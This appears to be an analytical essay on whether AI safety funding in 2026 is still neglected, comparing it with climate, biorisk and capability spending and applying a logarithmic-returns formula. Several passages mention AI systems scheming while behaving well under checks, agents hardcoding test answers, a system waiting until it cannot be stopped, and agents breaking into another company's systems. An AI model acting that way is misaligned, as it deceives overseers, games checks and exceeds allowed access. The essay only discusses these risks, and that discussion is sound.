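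Climate philanthropy is the easiest part of that benchmark to measure. Foundations and individuals gave $11.7–18.4 billion to climate mitigation in 2024, about 2.1% of all giving worldwide, according to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026). AI safety grants came to roughly $216–246 million that year, if Coefficient Giving's own figure is right, so climate got about 48 to 85 times as much. The $1.85 billion that Manifund expects for AI safety in 2026 would reduce that ratio to between 6 and 10, if climate giving has stayed the same. Climate giving may have grown, since Helen Mountford, in the Packard Foundation's *In conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford*, reports early signs that it held firm or rose in 2025.

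Manifund's list consists mostly of foundations and funds, so the closest comparison is with climate funding from foundations alone. ClimateWorks' *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* reports that this was $6 billion in 2024, up 30% in a year. That is 3.2 times the AI safety total for 2026. Another year of growth like 2026's would take AI safety to $6.1 billion, but nearly half of the 2026 growth came from a single funder, so it would be rash to count on a repeat.

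Including government spending widens the gap further. An older 80,000 Hours profile put the US government's direct spending on climate change at about $8 billion a year, roughly 100 times what all the governments in the earlier list spend on AI safety.

AI safety spending no longer looks small compared with other causes. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending at about $300 billion for global health and under $100 million for factory farming. AI safety spending passed $100 million in 2022, and its 2026 total is at least 18 times the factory farming figure, but only 1/160 of the global health figure. Coefficient Giving planned to give $1 billion to GiveWell's recommended charities in 2026, as much as it expected to spend on AI safety. The GiveWell money would add about 0.3% to global health spending, while the AI safety money would be more than all the other funders on Manifund's list combined expect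 to give.

However, a large budget can still be small relative to the work a problem requires. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that returns should fall more slowly in problems that need more work, because they contain more easy tasks. It gives the example of building a robust system of global governance, which involves vastly more work than eliminating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis. Tackling climate change also involves replacing the world's power stations and vehicles, which takes far more money than any plausible research programme. Climate's larger budget is therefore weak evidence that AI safety has too little funding.

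Linch, another participant in the 2023 debate, dealt with this by including importance and tractability in the comparison. Linch put quality-adjusted spending on the worst biological risks at about $1 billion a year. If AI safety scores ten times as high on importance and tractability combined, and returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar does the same good in either field when AI safety gets ten times as much money, or $10 billion a year. If it scores 100 times as high, the figure is $100 billion.

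Linch also gave a lower threshold of $1 billion a year for AI safety. Assuming the tenfold advantage, a moderate comparative advantage would then be enough to tip a talented person towards biological risks. But by Linch's assumptions, the next dollar for AI safety would still be worth ten times as much as the next dollar for biological risks. A moderate advantage wouldn't outweigh that, although 80,000 Hours thinks the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median.

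With AI safety spending at $1.85 billion, the next dollar for AI safety is worth about 5.4 times the next dollar for biological risks, if spending on biological risks is still $1 billion. Linch warned that this figure would probably change. AI safety's tenfold advantage is also an assumption, and someone who thinks the advantage is only twofold would now value the next dollar about equally in either field.

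The same debate shows how easily people argue from outdated totals. Linch started from an 80,000 Hours estimate of tens of millions of dollars, which Rose pointed out was for 2020. Thomas Larsen then put 2022 spending at about $200 million, including a guess of $100 million from FTX. Rose raised the Open Philanthropy portion by counting three-quarters of its longtermist community-building grants, a share chosen "at a whim", and Linch settled on about $300 million. McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* lists $117 million in grants, only $32 million of it from FTX, plus about $32 million a year for company teams. Linch's final estimate was therefore probably about twice the actual total.

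Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long worked on these risks, focused less on money. He wanted to see media attention lead to more than a few hundred people working specifically on the problem, and to governments putting it ahead of competing goals such as racing to build AI. The 1,100 people on the September 2025 list meet the first condition. The second is harder to judge, and Shulman cautioned against assuming that alarm leads to action. Even after COVID-19, he noted, Congress rejected a pandemic prevention bill the Biden administration had requested, and engineered pandemics stayed off most politicians' agenda.

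### Size against capability spending

AI safety fails this test. In 2026, capability spending is between 22 and 350 times safety spending, depending on what is counted. There is no agreed ratio at which the field would stop being neglected, but the best-known target is a third of AI research budgets. A third of OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on research computing alone would be about $15 billion, so safety spending would have to grow sevenfold even if the labs' budgets stayed the same. No trend in the figures suggests when AI safety would pass the test. The ratio is also a poor guide for donors.

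### What the next $1 million adds

The ITN formula is a more direct test. On the logarithmic curve, a donation's value is importance × tractability × the number of doublings it pays for, where tractability is the share of the problem that one doubling solves. The table applies the formula to a $1 million donation, using totals from the Centre for Effective Altruism for 2016, McAleese for 2024 and Manifund for 2026.

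| Year | Existing total, $ million | Increase from $1 million | In doublings | Value compared with 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6.56 | 15.2% | 0.205 | 1 |
| 2024 | 111.2 | 0.90% | 0.0129 | 1/16 |
| 2026 | 1,852 | 0.054% | 0.00078 | 1/263 |

If a doubling solves 1% of the problem, the donation solved about 0.2% of it in 2016 and solves less than 0.001% now.

The three totals cover different things, but the 2016 case still fails when they are matched more closely. Counting only technical work outside companies, and only Coefficient Giving's money in 2026, the value falls by a factor of about 130 instead of 263. Adding company teams to the 2026 total raises the factor from 263 to about 295.

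Cotton-Barratt's version of the curve uses all the money a field has ever received rather than one year's spending. Farquhar's totals for 2014 to 2016 add up to $11.6 million, and Manifund's Trace database listed $3.5 billion in grants from all years by November 2026. On those figures, the value of $1 million fell by a factor of about 290. If donors had spent another $10 million before 2014, the factor would be about 160.

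For the case to be as strong as it was in 2016, importance and tractability together would have to be about 263 times as high. They would have had to rise 16-fold by 2024.

Importance alone can't have risen enough to make up the difference. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting for leaders in existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Even if all of that risk came from AI, the same people would have to have put it at about 0.1% in 2016 for the rise to be large enough. People who were already funding the cause then presumably thought the risk was much higher.

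Tractability is also limited, because doubling spending can't solve more than the whole problem. If a doubling solved 1% of the problem in 2016, it would have to solve 263% now. A higher risk estimate and higher tractability could together be enough in theory. Someone who raised their estimate of the risk from 10% to 25% would need tractability to have risen about 105-fold, for example from 0.5% of the problem per doubling to 53%. They would have to believe that another $1.85 billion a year would solve about half of what remains.

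There are good reasons to think tractability has risen, though not by that much. In 2016, nobody could experiment on anything like today's models. Early groundwork can also uncover easy tasks, as *Against neglectedness* points out. The philosopher Will MacAskill expects that organisations will increasingly be able to expand by buying AI labour, without a hiring round or a drop in quality. Coefficient Giving's technical grantmakers thought their impact per dollar held steady from 2024 to 2025, but their estimate covers only one of the ten years of growth.

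AI safety may still be a good use of money. If an additional dollar in 2016 did 1,000 times as much good as a donor's best alternative, an additional dollar today would do about four times as much good as that alternative.

*Against neglectedness* raises a more basic objection to the calculation. Some problems yield almost no benefit until they are completely solved, and the essay suggests that AI alignment may be one of them, since a nearly right solution might still end in disaster. If solving the problem takes a fixed amount of work, each unit of work contributes equally, whether it comes first or last. For example, if alignment costs $10 billion in total, $1 million pays for 0.01% of the work now, just as it did in 2016.

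But this objection assumes that the total cost is known. If nobody knows whether the job will take $10 million or $100 billion, and each order of magnitude in between is equally likely, the chance that the next dollar finishes it is inversely proportional to the money already spent, which gives the logarithmic curve again. The objection is strongest for people who are confident about how much alignment will cost, and there are few of them.

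The calculation also covers only money, and the result for people is different. One reply to *Against neglectedness* suggested measuring a field's effective resources as the square root of funding times the square root of talent. If returns are logarithmic, the value of the next dollar then depends only on existing funding, and the value of the next worker only on existing staff. Between 2022 and 2025, funding grew from $117 million to $566 million and staff from about 400 to 1,100. Under this model, the value of the next dollar fell to about a fifth of its 2022 level, and the value of the next worker to a little over a third. The model fits the view, widespread at the February 2026 meeting, that the field is short of talent, not funding.

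A few small funders still have far more good applications than money. In July 2026, grantmaking.ai, a new programme hosted by Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 of the 581 projects that applied. Reviewers had endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding them all would have cost under $1.8 million, or 0.1% of what Manifund expects the field to receive this year. Some of them may have found money elsewhere, and a reviewer's endorsement doesn't prove that a project is good, but the shortfall suggests that the field could still put another million dollars to good use.

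### Whether the work would happen anyway

80,000 Hours recommends asking whether markets, governments or other altruists are likely to solve a problem, and who would step in if you didn't. AI companies are the most important candidates for AI safety.

The argument that AI companies will do the work is that each company will shift money between making models more capable and making them safer until an extra dollar earns about the same from either. Safety earns something because businesses don't want an AI agent that leaks customers' personal data, or one that passes its software tests by writing the expected answers into the code. One forum writer thought poor alignment, rather than lack of ability, was probably the biggest obstacle to selling agents that use software tools.

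If so, a donor who pays for this kind of research largely saves the company money. Suppose a donor funds a $1 million project, and a company would otherwise have paid for 80% of it. The donor adds only $200,000 of safety work, and the company has $800,000 to spend on something else, perhaps capabilities. The donation is then worth a fifth of what the formula gives, and this reduction is in addition to the 263-fold fall.

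Pay supports this argument, because some employers offer safety researchers more than companies pay for work they consider charity. MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, says that a new technical safety researcher could get about $1 million a year at some employers, including equity.

Sceptics usually reply that these incentives cover only some of the problems, because customers reward a company for preventing failures they can see. A scheming model, which behaves well whenever anyone checks while secretly pursuing its own aims, may sell just as well as an honest one. Sceptics add that a company can usually earn more by making its model faster, cheaper or more engaging than by studying how it works inside. Some also fear that safety research would be among the first things companies cut if investors became less generous.

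People who trust the market more reply that business customers care about scheming too, and that improvements in alignment may be cheaper to find because it has had less work than performance. This is plausible for small-scale deception, which a customer would eventually notice, but much less plausible for a system that waits until it can't be stopped. The harm from such a system would fall mostly on people who never bought the product, and no company could compensate them, so a company has little financial reason to prepare for it.

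A broader argument than the commercial one is that visible failures frighten companies and governments into working harder on safety. That work reduces the failures, people relax, and the effort falls again. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, one writer argued that companies had much stronger reasons to invest in safety than before. By this argument, donors who prevent visible failures partly replace work that the failures would have prompted. The writer preferred to fund policy advocacy, ways to verify treaties, and alignment research aimed at much more capable systems.

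The writer also suggested that companies should perhaps not use AI control methods yet, because those might suppress useful warnings. This is risky because, as the writer accepted, the thermostat stops working once an AI system is able to take over, and nobody knows in advance when that will be.

Vasco Grilo asked Shulman how the few hundred specialists compared with everyone else whose actions affect AI risk, since everyone else's contribution might not be close to zero. Shulman replied in 2023 that people focused on the problem attempt whole categories of work that the wider world doesn't, and that the specialists' work has its own curve of diminishing returns. If that's right, we can't tell much about the value of an extra dollar for research on scheming from the amount companies spend on reliable products.

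### Neglected parts of a well-funded field

The formula applies to part of a field as well as to the whole. Suppose a field gets $1 billion a year, with $990 million going to one problem and $10 million to another. If the two problems are equally important and tractable, the next dollar does 99 times as much good on the second, even though the field as a whole is well funded.

Charities often divide their money this unevenly. *Against neglectedness* counted 76 animal charities in the UK and found only four that seemed to focus on factory farming, which its author considered by far the most important near-term problem for animals. ClimateWorks reports that climate philanthropy is heavily concentrated in the United States and Europe, even as the shift to clean energy speeds up in poorer countries. Within AI safety, the Corrigibility Research Fund supports work on systems that accept correction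 from people. It had awarded about $207,000 in grants and prizes in 2026 by the start of November, or 0.01% of the field's expected total. Other funders may support the same research, but the fund could pay for only eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

This reasoning is easy to abuse, because someone with a favourite project can make it look neglected by defining the problem narrowly enough. 80,000 Hours warns that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. But a narrower problem is also less important. If research on corrigibility would remove a hundredth of the danger from AI, and doubling spending would solve the same share of the corrigibility problem as of AI safety as a whole, then the next dollar would do equal good in both only if corrigibility's budget were a hundredth of the field's.

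MacAskill has made the most prominent case for moving to less crowded questions. In October 2025, he argued that the effective altruism movement should put more people and money into several areas that AI safety doesn't normally cover:

- AI welfare, which asks whether AI systems can be harmed and what people would owe them
- AI character, or how a system should behave and what values it should have
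- small groups using AI to seize power
- AI-driven persuasion
- the governance of space

He thought that additional people would generally do more good in these areas than in technical safety or safety governance. AI safety had training programmes such as MATS to bring in new researchers, while many of the other areas had almost nothing. He suggested that about 15% of people in the movement should work outside its traditional causes for now, rising to 30% or more.

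MacAskill wanted work on AI safety to continue, and he did not argue that it had enough money. He accepted that his main arguments would look weak to anyone who thought an AI takeover very likely. He also admitted that the new areas could absorb far fewer people, because they had few organisations to join. They reminded him of AI takeover risk around 2014, when the whole AI safety field spent $1.75 million. The logarithmic formula is least reliable for fields that small, so low spending in the new areas doesn't show that a large donation would do much good.

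Nick Laing, replying to MacAskill, thought the movement should be cautious about hurrying people on to the next idea, because they take years to build up skills and influence in a field. MacAskill replied that the best causes do far more good than the average, so having the wrong priorities wastes much of a movement's potential. The two positions are compatible if newcomers go to the new areas and experienced people mostly stay where they are.

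People at the February 2026 meeting leaned towards MacAskill's view. Of the 59 who answered, 43 wanted more resources for the risk that people use AI to seize power, whereas opinion leaned slightly towards fewer resources for the risk of misaligned AI taking over. Only 15% put technical safety research among the areas that most needed significantly more money and people, ranking it tenth of 14. Those who expected human-level AI by 2032 tended to want more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected human-level AI later tended to want less.

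One critic pointed out that the organisers had invited people with similar views and that widely read memos for the meeting had promoted the risk of human takeovers. Some respondents may also have thought the question was about dividing a fixed budget, so a vote for less would mean only that they thought something else deserved more. The survey is decent evidence of what one influential group believed, but only weakly indicates where an extra dollar would do the most good.

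Some money has since gone to areas that MacAskill considered separate from AI safety. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers launched in September 2026 with €50 million over three to seven years, includes concentration of power among its subjects. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, funds work on AI welfare. Manifund's total already includes both funders, so part of the growth in "AI safety" funding is growth in these other areas.

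### The answers and their dates

The dates below are for the first year in which a published total crosses each threshold.

| Test | Answer | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| More money than factory farming | Yes | 2022 |
| More money than the worst biological risks | Yes, if those still get about $1 billion a year | 2026 |
| As much money as climate philanthropy | No | No date |
| A third of the leading labs' research budgets | No | No date |
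| Next dollar worth less than a tenth of its 2016 value | Yes, if returns are logarithmic | 2022 |
| Next dollar worth less than a hundredth of its 2016 value | Yes, if returns are logarithmic | 2026 |
| Companies would do the work anyway | Largely for failures that customers can see, probably not for hidden ones | No date |
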